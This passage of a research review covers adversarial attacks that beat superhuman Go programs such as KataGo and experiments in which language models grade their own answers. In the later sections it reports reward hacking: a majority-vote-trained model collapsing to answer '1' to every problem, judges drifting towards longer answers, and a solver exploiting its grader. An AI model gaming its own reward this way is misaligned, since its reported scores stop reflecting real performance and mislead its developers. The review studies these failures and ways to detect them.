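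Ordinary self-play found perfect play in sample games on square boards, where the winning strategy is simple. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving a single row and a single column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other side. Non-square boards lack this symmetry, and giving the network the last few positions as well as the current one didn't help on them.

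The Connect Four results are harder to interpret. The solver's moves helped, but the program still made at least one error in every game. The network may have been too limited, or the training too short. The solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of the recorded errors may have only delayed a win.

Kong and colleagues also looked directly for misleading game results. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that were lost for the player to move, the ordinary self-play program still won because its opponent didn't take advantage. On the 10×11 Chomp board, this happened in only 4% of lost positions.

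That figure omits the opposite error, in which a player loses from a winning position. Since players alternate and every game of Chomp has a winner, the published totals imply that about 30% of the winning positions on the 10×11 board ended in a loss. Overall, roughly a fifth of the positions in those games led to the opposite of the result under perfect play.

But wrong results alone do not explain the poor play. On the 9×10 board, the same calculation gives about 16% for both versions, yet the solver-trained program chose far more of the right moves. A single late mistake can reverse the result for every earlier position, even if both sides had played perfectly until then. The solver's moves guided the policy toward correct play despite these misleading results, while ordinary self-play had no such correction.

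Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully isolated the cause. They also tested only the finished networks, so they cannot tell whether the share of misleading results grew during training, as amplification would require, or was high from the start.

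## Adversarial tests of superhuman Go programs

Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board, so researchers can't compare a program's moves with perfect play as they did for Nim and chess endings. They can instead train an opponent to beat one particular program. If the opponent succeeds, the games show which positions the program misjudges.

Most of this work has targeted KataGo, a leading open-source program that, like AlphaZero, trains its value network on real game results. Wang and colleagues estimate that its best network in 2022 played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it used more than 128 simulations per move.

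### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze that network so it couldn't learn from its defeats, and trained a much smaller network, the attacker, by having it play against KataGo. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from positions where it was to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it couldn't access the network's parameters.

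The main innovation was in the attacker's search, which sampled a reply from KataGo's own policy whenever it reached a position with KataGo to move. In ordinary self-play, the search picks the opponent's moves as the program itself would. Suppose a trap wins (+1) if KataGo fails to defend and loses (−1) if it defends, and KataGo's policy fails to defend 95% of the time. The trap's value is about −1 in a search that assumes the correct defence, but 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 in one that samples KataGo's replies.

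This method underestimates KataGo when KataGo is also searching, because the policy alone makes more mistakes. Simulating KataGo's search as well would be more accurate, but it would multiply the computation by the number of simulations KataGo uses.

The attacker started by playing randomly and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version. Once it reached the final version, KataGo was given more and more search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

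The first attacker trained this way exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. It reached positions in which KataGo passed while behind under the scoring rules in use, then passed too and won. It beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its last move was above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them.

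Some observers suspected that KataGo was following the human custom of agreeing which stones are lost before counting the score. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because they had switched off the features that support that custom, and KataGo had trained on the rules they used. The attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 simulations per move, and a hand-written rule against passing too early also defeated it completely. Wang and colleagues then added that rule to KataGo and trained their adversary again, which produced a much more powerful attack.

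### How the cyclic attack works

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19×19. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty and removes its stones. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

The attacker first places a few stones that look certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds them, and its stones join into a closed ring, which Wang and colleagues call a *cyclic group*. Over the next hundred or so moves, the attacker builds a wall around the ring. KataGo takes territory elsewhere and builds a large lead, but doesn't protect the ring. Eventually the attacker fills the ring's last liberty and captures the whole group, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

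KataGo normally has plenty of time to save its group, for example by capturing the stones inside the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, it could still have done so until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

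The closed shape itself seems to cause the error. In a position from a real game, Wang and colleagues opened the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This did not change the best moves or the fate of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly when a group forms a ring. Information about a group passes from stone to stone through the network's layers, and in a ring it can return to its starting point without the network detecting that it has. The network might then rate a ring with three liberties as safe as a group with six or nine. Wang and colleagues found a few parts of the network that respond very differently to closed and broken rings, which is consistent with Wu's hypothesis but doesn't confirm it.

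### Search, other programs and human players

The attacker used 600 simulations per move in all the games below.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo used the rule against early passing in the first two rows but not in the last two. The rule wasn't responsible for the losses, since the attacker won 97.3% of games at 4,096 simulations when KataGo played without it. The win rate at ten million simulations comes from only fifty games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. KataGo lost most of those games even though that much search takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

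More search helped KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested it on ten positions in which it had made the decisive mistake against an earlier version of the attacker, and with 500,000 simulations it found a winning move in eight. But the attacker later trained against opponents that searched more, and its traps came to take longer to close. In samples of 25 games, the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five even with a billion simulations for each.

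Training the attacker also took much less compute than training KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated the figure at 14% of KataGo's training compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) revised it to 10% after raising the estimate of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% by the original estimate, already won 94% of games at 4,096 simulations.

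Yet the attacker was poor at ordinary Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and reached a novice-level rank of about 17 kyu. A novice among the researchers beat it as both Black and White. This non-transitive result shows that Wang and colleagues had not simply trained a better Go player with less compute.

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, not those of its actual opponent, and even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

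People adapted the attack more successfully. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The same method beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations per move, and other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The weakness is therefore common among strong Go programs and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

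### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses against these attacks. They trained new attackers against each defended program, because a program that beats a known attacker may only have learned to avoid that attacker's version of the trap.

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022. Wu spent several hours choosing positions with cyclic groups, including pairs that differed only in details such as the number of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new network at 1,600 simulations. After the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 simulations.

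For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play.

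The table gives the new attackers' results, all at 600 simulations per move. The last column compares each attacker's total training compute with that of the defended program. The attacker's total includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defended program | New attacker | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
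| Seeded positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, same attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
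| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from an early attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the original attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it would then have to capture one stone back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the attacker's groups that had looked lost survives. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

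In early 2024 Wu added positions from the first two attacks in the table to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker's win rate at 512 simulations had fallen from 91% to zero, and the cyclic attacker's at 4,096 had fallen from 65% to 3%. Adding positions to training works well against attacks the developers already know. But a new attacker with a larger ring soon beat the May network, after extra training that used less than 1% of KataGo's total compute. The team's Go expert imitated this attack and beat the December network at 4,096 simulations on the third attempt.

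In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 simulations. The attackers recovered by changing the ring's size or position, or the stones inside it. A person who can defend against one of these variations can almost certainly defend against all of them, but KataGo's improvements didn't reliably work against new variations.

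The nine rounds still gave KataGo some protection. Two attackers trained separately from the nine-round series won most games at 512 simulations, but at 4,096 they won only 4% and 5%, whereas the original KataGo had lost 97% at that setting. The ninth-round attacker did much better, but it built on all the earlier rounds and had far more training. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a program might become fully robust if it could train on a large enough collection of attacks, which would require a way to find them with less compute.

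The transformer's last figure, 467%, greatly overstates its robustness because the transformer had little training. Training the original attacker had already taken about four times the transformer's training compute, and adapting it to the transformer took only about 73%. Without any adaptation, the original attacker still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 simulations.

### KataGo's hand-picked starting positions

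KataGo's developers had been choosing starting positions by hand for years before the cyclic attack. In 2019 they tried this with a problem that is often considered the hardest ever composed in Go, from a Japanese collection of 1713. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post by Jane Street, the trading firm that supported KataGo's early development, every earlier program the developers knew of had almost completely failed to analyze it correctly. The developers trained KataGo for another week, starting about 70% of its games from the problem or from variations people had studied. They gave it no recommended moves or evaluations.

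KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found and suggested several new ones. The training process was otherwise much the same, so the network could evidently learn these positions, but ordinary games had included too few of them. Jane Street describes the run as informal, and the problem still has no certain solution. The run also covered only one problem, whereas a defence against cyclic attacks has to cover a whole class of shapes.

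Self-play training also left KataGo misjudging some openings. The best known is the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner sequence in which a player has to find several unusual moves to avoid falling behind. KataGo's developers corrected this weakness by adding many variations of the sequence to its training. By late 2023, about 14% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions that rarely arise in ordinary self-play.

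Tseng and colleagues didn't have those positions when they trained their transformer, and it seems to have developed the same weakness. It played at about the level of a top human professional and won two of three games against professionals, but it lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger. For the next game, the researchers asked the same opponent to avoid the sequence, and the transformer won. One game is weak evidence, but early versions of KataGo had the same problem with a different type of network, so the most likely explanation for the weakness in this opening is a lack of suitable training games.

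KataGo's usual strength ratings may not show whether such repairs work. The program's training history describes "mixed results" from 40 days of experiments with outside data in 2020. Its 40-block network was rated 1687 before the experiments and 1690 about four weeks into them, although later changes to the learning rate produced large gains. These ratings come mainly from games against earlier networks in the same run, and such games would seldom test a rare weakness.

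In August 2026 KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks. The run's public update log tracks their playing strength but doesn't include win rates against cyclic attackers. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was much weaker, so its losses don't establish that the new networks are vulnerable, but the new architecture alone is not enough reason to assume they are safe.

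### Did self-play cause the weakness?

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all combine self-play, tree search and convolutional networks, so comparing them doesn't reveal the source of their shared weakness. The weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, since a transformer failed too. Convolution was a plausible cause because it combines information from nearby points layer by layer, while recognising a ring may require information from distant parts of the board, which a transformer can compare directly.

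The transformer result is good evidence that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness. The transformer had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper one might do better. But it also misjudged a ring on an 11×11 board, where distances are shorter. Black was winning, but at 512 simulations the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. The transformer also kept KataGo's input features and output layers, which might also contribute to the weakness.

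Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents of its own strength that judge positions the same way may explore too little to discover that it misjudges rings. They also acknowledge that the weakness could come from deep learning more generally. Their results weaken the case for another suspected cause, but they didn't test the role of self-play directly by training a comparable program without it.

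The history of the Flying Dagger supports the self-play explanation, as does the rarity of cyclic groups in normal games. But the defended programs trained on many games with cyclic groups and still lost to new variations, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole cause. Self-play may explain why the original error went uncorrected, while the network's poor generalisation explains why the corrections were so narrow. A defender of the self-play explanation could reply that the added games covered only a few kinds of cyclic group, and that their results still depended on players who misjudged such groups.

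Tseng and colleagues mention a partial comparison with another group's network, which combined convolution with a transformer. It handled a set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable. It learned from existing games rather than its own, but Tseng and colleagues say the training games for this network and a similar one came from convolutional programs as well as people, so it may have learned the programs' mistakes.

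It is also unclear whether the weakness grew during training, as amplification would require. Tseng and colleagues tested successive versions of their transformer and of a small convolutional network against the original attacker. Both became more vulnerable as they became stronger, and neither later recovered. The attacker had never trained against either network, so it had not adapted to their final versions. But a weak player can survive an attack by accident. Wang and colleagues noticed that an early version of KataGo made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of these happened to save a large group from an earlier form of the attack, which usually didn't target rings. The same could happen with rings, so a rising loss rate doesn't prove that the value network got worse at judging them.

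A controlled experiment could separate the effect of self-play from the effect of how often rings of stones appear in training. Researchers would train four programs with the same network, search and number of positions. Two would learn from their own games, and two from games between people or programs that had never trained by self-play. Within each pair, one program's training data would include rings at a fixed low rate and the other's at a fixed high rate. Researchers would check the correct result for each ring by hand or by exhaustive local search.

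Each program would then face several newly trained attackers with equal compute. The programs would need to be of similar playing strength, because a weaker one could lose simply by playing worse. If the self-play programs lost more often even when they had seen as many rings as the others, self-play itself would be the cause. If only the number of rings mattered, the cause would be the choice of training positions, and self-play would contribute only by producing so few rings. If all four programs failed on unfamiliar rings, the network or the learning method would be the better explanation.

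The researchers could also test for amplification by saving each program at regular intervals during training and having its value network evaluate the same ring positions, each paired with a nearly identical position in which the ring is broken. If the error grew on the closed rings but not on the broken ones, that would show that training was making this particular error worse.

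## Experiments with language models that grade their own answers

Amplification is much easier to measure with mathematics problems than with Go. Researchers can hide the true answers from a language model while it trains on its own grades, then use those answers to plot its accuracy alongside the reward it gave itself. Writing and summarising tasks have no true answers, so researchers need another judge for them.

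### Gains, and who judged them

Yuan and colleagues ran their self-rewarding loop for two rounds after the seed training. GPT-4 compared successive versions on 256 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. It preferred the first-round model's answer in 55.5% of cases and the seed-trained model's in 11.7%. The second round brought a similar gain, and its model won 47.7% of comparisons with the first-round model and lost 12.5%. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and their verdicts followed the same trend.

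The model also became a slightly better judge. Its rankings of pairs of answers matched human rankings 78.7% of the time before the self-graded rounds and 81.7% after. But people had written those answers, so these figures don't measure how well the model judged its own answers.

The model's answers also became 2.3 times as long, and judges often prefer longer answers. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Yuan and colleagues expected no gain on these tests because the training prompts had little to do with either. They called their results preliminary and left open whether the loop could lead to reward hacking.

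In SERL, by Ou and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-8B writes four responses to each prompt and compares every pair several times. Responses that win more comparisons earn more reward. The model also earns reward as a judge when a verdict agrees with the overall ranking that its own verdicts produce. This makes its judgments more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

Within a few dozen steps, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. This benchmark uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and corrects the score for length. GPT-4o gave the trained model a win rate against the original of 62.8% for summaries and 61.5% for stories. These judges were all language models and may share some of Qwen's preferences.

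Ou and colleagues also removed SERL's safeguards one at a time. SERL normally counts a comparison only if the two responses differ in length by less than about 20%, and it gives a shorter winner extra credit. Without this rule, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens within a few steps, compared with about 600 with it. SERL also swaps the order of the responses in half the comparisons. Without the swap, the judge came to favour whichever response came second. Self-grading strengthened both biases, and SERL avoids them only because its designers knew to look for them.

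### How majority-vote training collapsed

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. Comparison runs based the reward on the true answers instead.

On two of the three training sets, training with majority votes and training with true answers worked about equally well, and both roughly doubled the model's accuracy on held-out competition problems. The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, many of them harder. On DAPO, the majority-vote run did as well as the run with true answers at first, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the other run kept improving. The majority-vote run had used at most 9,600 problems by then, so it peaked before finishing one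 pass through the set.

As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with unrelated words followed by the final answer 1. These responses earned almost the full reward, although they could be right only on problems whose answer was 1. This is a clear case of amplification because the gap G(t) had widened and true performance had collapsed.

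A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. The 7B model collapsed on one of the other sets too, after more than two passes, so easier problems had only delayed the failure.

Shafayat and colleagues found that training stayed stable, with comparable accuracy, when they recorded the starting model's votes once and used them as fixed labels. A model that always answers 1 then earns a reward only on the few problems whose recorded label is 1. If the model instead votes again at every step, the labels change along with its answers.

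Training on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse for three full passes. Shafayat and colleagues could select these problems without knowing the true answers, by choosing those on which the starting model's samples agreed most. The reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, and the researchers accept that longer training might still end in collapse.

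### The same rise and fall under five rewards

He et al. tested whether a different reward or better settings would avoid the problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards, all computed from the model's own outputs, and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem. Accuracy rose and then fell under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

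The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 90%, the probability of a 10-token response is 35% and that of a 100-token response is about 0.003%. Two rewards used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, averaged over all the tokens, and the model lowered that average by repeating predictable text.

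He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the entropy rewards. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. These results closely match the sharpening theorem, although its proof concerns majority votes.

Training on one problem can still help with another. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the highest-rewarded answer was usually wrong and trained on each alone. Each time, the model began to answer two other problems correctly. However, the same two had changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so the model was probably close to solving them from the start.

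### Why training on fewer problems is safer

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, keeping every run at 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the 32-problem and 512-problem runs with three random seeds gave the same results. In the smallest run, the model saw each problem 600 times and its reward approached 1, but its accuracy remained stable.

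Even training on 32 problems chosen so that almost every initial vote was wrong did no lasting harm. The votes on those problems stayed wrong, but accuracy on separate competition tests improved. He et al. think that the model memorises answers to a small set without changing how it handles other problems. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the model trained on 512.

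Ding (2026) offers a mathematical explanation in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Some changes to a network push its answers to all problems in the same direction, for example towards the number 1. With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each. The shared push doesn't slow down, because every problem adds to it. It grows while the model is undecided and fades once the model is confident, so a larger training set gives the push more time to take over.

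In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers and each vote uses three samples. If p is the probability of the preferred answer, training strengthens the preference at a rate proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which peaks at F* ≈ 0.096, when p is about 79%. For starting values of p between 50% and that point, collapse begins at roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F))

training problems, where F takes its starting value, δ is the initial size of the common push and λ measures how strongly it affects each problem. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, a model that starts out 62% sure of its answers can train on about 900 problems before it collapses. One that starts out 73% sure can train on about 8,000.

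Simulations confirmed the formula's main predictions. In a small Transformer, removing the common direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the formula is not yet useful in practice, because forecasts based on the Transformer's initial state were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that training can work despite so many wrong votes because each update combines the effects of a whole batch of problems. If 100 errors of equal size push the network in unrelated directions, their combined effect is only about 10 times that of one error, while 100 correct signals pushing in the same direction have 100 times the effect of one.

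Wilson and colleagues compared majority-vote updates with true-answer updates on five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems, but they estimated that the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these. Reversing up to 30% of the true rewards at random did not change the direction of the update. Reversing the same number according to response length did, because those errors all shifted the update the same way.

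These results mean that accuracy can exceed the ceiling implied by the sharpening theorem, which treats each question separately. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, the majority answer on held-out problems changed from wrong to right about three times as often as repeated sampling alone would produce. The run that used true answers still finished ahead.

The two explanations are compatible because unrelated errors mostly cancel, while errors that push the model in the same direction on many problems can build up until every answer is the same. Wilson and colleagues measured how closely errors aligned at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps. The collapse on DAPO began hundreds of steps into training, so these measurements can't show whether the errors become more alike in between.

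### Measuring bias towards confident mistakes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, define three measures of what goes wrong with a model's rewards. *Reward noise* is the average difference between the reward an answer receives and the reward it deserves. *Self-feedback bias* measures how closely the reward follows the model's own scoring, and equals 1 when a model votes alone. *Symmetry bias* shows whether the errors mostly reward wrong answers or mostly fail to reward right ones. It is

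(missed reward ÷ undeserved reward) − (accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

The second term is what the first would be if errors were equally common among right and wrong answers, so a negative value means too much undeserved reward.

Suppose a model answers two problems 16 times each. On the first, 12 answers are right, so the vote is right and every reward is correct. On the second, ten answers agree on the same mistake, two are right and four are scattered, so the vote rewards ten wrong answers and fails to reward the two right ones. In total, 12 of the 32 rewards are incorrect, which makes the reward noise 0.375. Across both problems, 14 answers are right and 18 are wrong, so the symmetry bias is 2/10 − 14/18, or about −0.58.

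Undeserved rewards did more damage than missed rewards in Tan and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on artificial arithmetic problems with a majority-vote reward, which brought it to 57.6% accuracy. Correcting every missed reward raised this to 74.8%, while correcting every undeserved reward raised it to 96.0%. Correcting just 30% of the undeserved rewards did slightly better than correcting all the missed ones. Undeserved rewards were more common, which could explain part of the difference, but they were still more harmful in a separate test that held the total amount of error constant.

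The proposed remedy, RLER, trains several copies of a model on different parts of the data and pools their answers. When the pooled vote is close, an answer's reward depends more on its share of the votes and less on whether it won. RLER also trains on fewer of the winning answers when the copies disagree. At the end, it merges the copies into a single model.

The table compares RLER with other rewards. The first two columns of results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of competition problems, and the last is for the 1.5B model on arithmetic. RLER used two copies for the competition problems and four for arithmetic.

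| Reward used in training | Competition accuracy | Right at least once in eight tries | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% |
| The model's own verdict | 13.4% | 22.5% | 48.3% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% | 71.5% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% |

Tan and colleagues describe RLER as performing within 3.6% of training on true answers. This is the relative difference on competition problems, where the absolute difference was 1.4 percentage points and RLER achieved 89% of the possible gain. On arithmetic, it achieved only 58% of the possible gain. A model that directly judged its own answers to competition problems performed far worse after training than before.

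The third column shows a decline that is not visible in average accuracy. Every reward except the true answers left the model less likely to solve a competition problem at least once in eight tries, as expected from sharpening.

The copies in RLER are also only partly independent, because they start as the same model. They diverged early in training, and at one point their joint vote was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the average copy. By the end this advantage had shrunk to 2.1 points, perhaps because the copies had come to share more of their mistakes.

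### Small models, mathematics and short runs

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model's votes are right more often, which should delay collapse. The 14B model's failure on DAPO suggests that a moderate increase in size is not enough to prevent it.

The results also depend on the starting model. In He and colleagues' tests, reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout for a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions, but fell to almost zero by step 200 for a plain Qwen model of the same size. A plain Llama model failed by step 40. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps.

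Much of the work uses Qwen models, some of which improve even with random rewards, according to earlier research that Ding cites. An early gain may therefore have little to do with the accuracy of the votes. When Tan and colleagues gave random rewards on their arithmetic problems, the model did not improve, so the gains they report on that task must come from information in the rewards.

There is less evidence outside mathematics. Tan and colleagues trained a 7B model on questions from many subjects and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 54.1% with majority voting, 55.1% with RLER and 56.4% with true answers. Majority voting requires checking whether two answers agree, which is difficult for essays or advice. SERL avoids that problem by comparing answers in pairs, but its reported gains come from runs of only a few dozen steps.

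Short training runs can hide instability. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that graded its solutions by answering yes-or-no questions about them. Accuracy improved and levelled off, but it dropped sharply when the researchers continued training well beyond that point, even as the reward kept rising. Giving the grader the true answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the drop.

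### Which signs warn of collapse

A developer without true answers can still watch several signs, but most of them also appear in training that is going well.

| Sign | Needs true answers | In a collapse | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assigned reward | No | Jumps towards its maximum | Also gets close to its maximum in stable runs |
| Divergence from the starting model | No | Rises sharply as accuracy falls | Useful training moves the model too |
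| Uncertainty about the next token | No | Falls in some runs and surges in others | Also falls while accuracy is improving |
| Variety of final answers across problems | No | Nearly disappears | Misses mistakes that differ between problems |
| Accuracy on held-out problems | Yes | Falls | Small test sets are noisy |

On its own, the reward is the least informative sign of collapse. It approached 1 both in He and colleagues' stable run on 32 problems and in the DAPO run that collapsed. A sudden jump in reward is a stronger warning sign than a high level, but in the DAPO run the jump came when accuracy was already falling.

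Divergence is more useful when researchers can compare it with a healthy run, because no general threshold separates safe from unsafe values. On the easiest third of DAPO, divergence rose slightly higher in self-graded training than in training with true answers, but it stayed far below its level in the collapsed run.

A model that gives the same answer every time it sees a particular problem may just have become confident. Shafayat and colleagues saw this after training on 30 competition problems, and accuracy stayed high. But something has almost certainly gone wrong if the model gives the same answer to unrelated problems, which a developer can detect by counting the distinct final answers across a large set of problems.

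This sign is less reliable when training also rewards variety. Ding added a bonus for spreading answers across the available options, which stopped the small Transformer from giving one answer to everything. Its answers then developed a different pattern shared across problems, and it still lost accuracy.

Held-out problems with known answers are the most dependable check. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems. Stopping training when accuracy on these peaked kept the model close to its best on every other test. With one answer per problem and accuracy near 50%, this sample has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so a small decline could go unnoticed. Taking several answers per problem reduces this error and lets developers track the share of problems the model solves at least once, which can fall while average accuracy rises.

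A brief drop in reward accuracy isn't always a reason to stop training. A study by He and colleagues trained models to grade their own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the solver began to exploit the grader, but it later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

He and colleagues also use collapse to test a starting model. They run majority-vote training with aggressive settings and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from later training on true answers, and the test used about a sixth as many tokens as that training. The test as they define it requires true answers to measure reward accuracy, although they describe it as needing none.

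## Experiments with models that also write their own problems

When a model trains on problems written by others, its errors in judgement can corrupt only the answers. A model that also writes the problems can produce questions that have no answer, and a majority vote will still select one of its responses as correct. Each round of training also changes the problems the model writes for the next round, so bad questions and bad answers can reinforce each other.

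### Two early systems and their gains

Zhao and colleagues started Absolute Zero from a single program, which returns its input unchanged. When the solver's task is to write a program, it sees half of a set of examples, and Python tests its program on the other half. A program that only lists the answers the solver saw therefore fails. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs.

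This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on code and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. A 3B model gained 5.7 points and a 14B model about 13. Most of the 7B model's improvement came in mathematics, although it had trained only on code. An 8B Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from another method that used human-selected problems.

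R-Zero drops Python and works on mathematics questions in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, describe a proposer and a solver that start as copies of one model and then train separately. The label for each question is the majority vote of the solver's ten answers. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1 before the penalty, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. A filter then keeps only the questions with three to seven matching answers, and the solver trains on those.

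Three rounds of self-play training raised a 4B Qwen model's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to about 49%, but the score fell in the fourth round. Training on questions from an untrained proposer raised the average to 45%, so training the proposer accounts for only part of the gain.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which one model fills both roles. The table gives each version's test score and the share of its labels that matched answers from Google's Gemini model.

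| Round | Two models: score | Two models: labels right | One model: score | One model: labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

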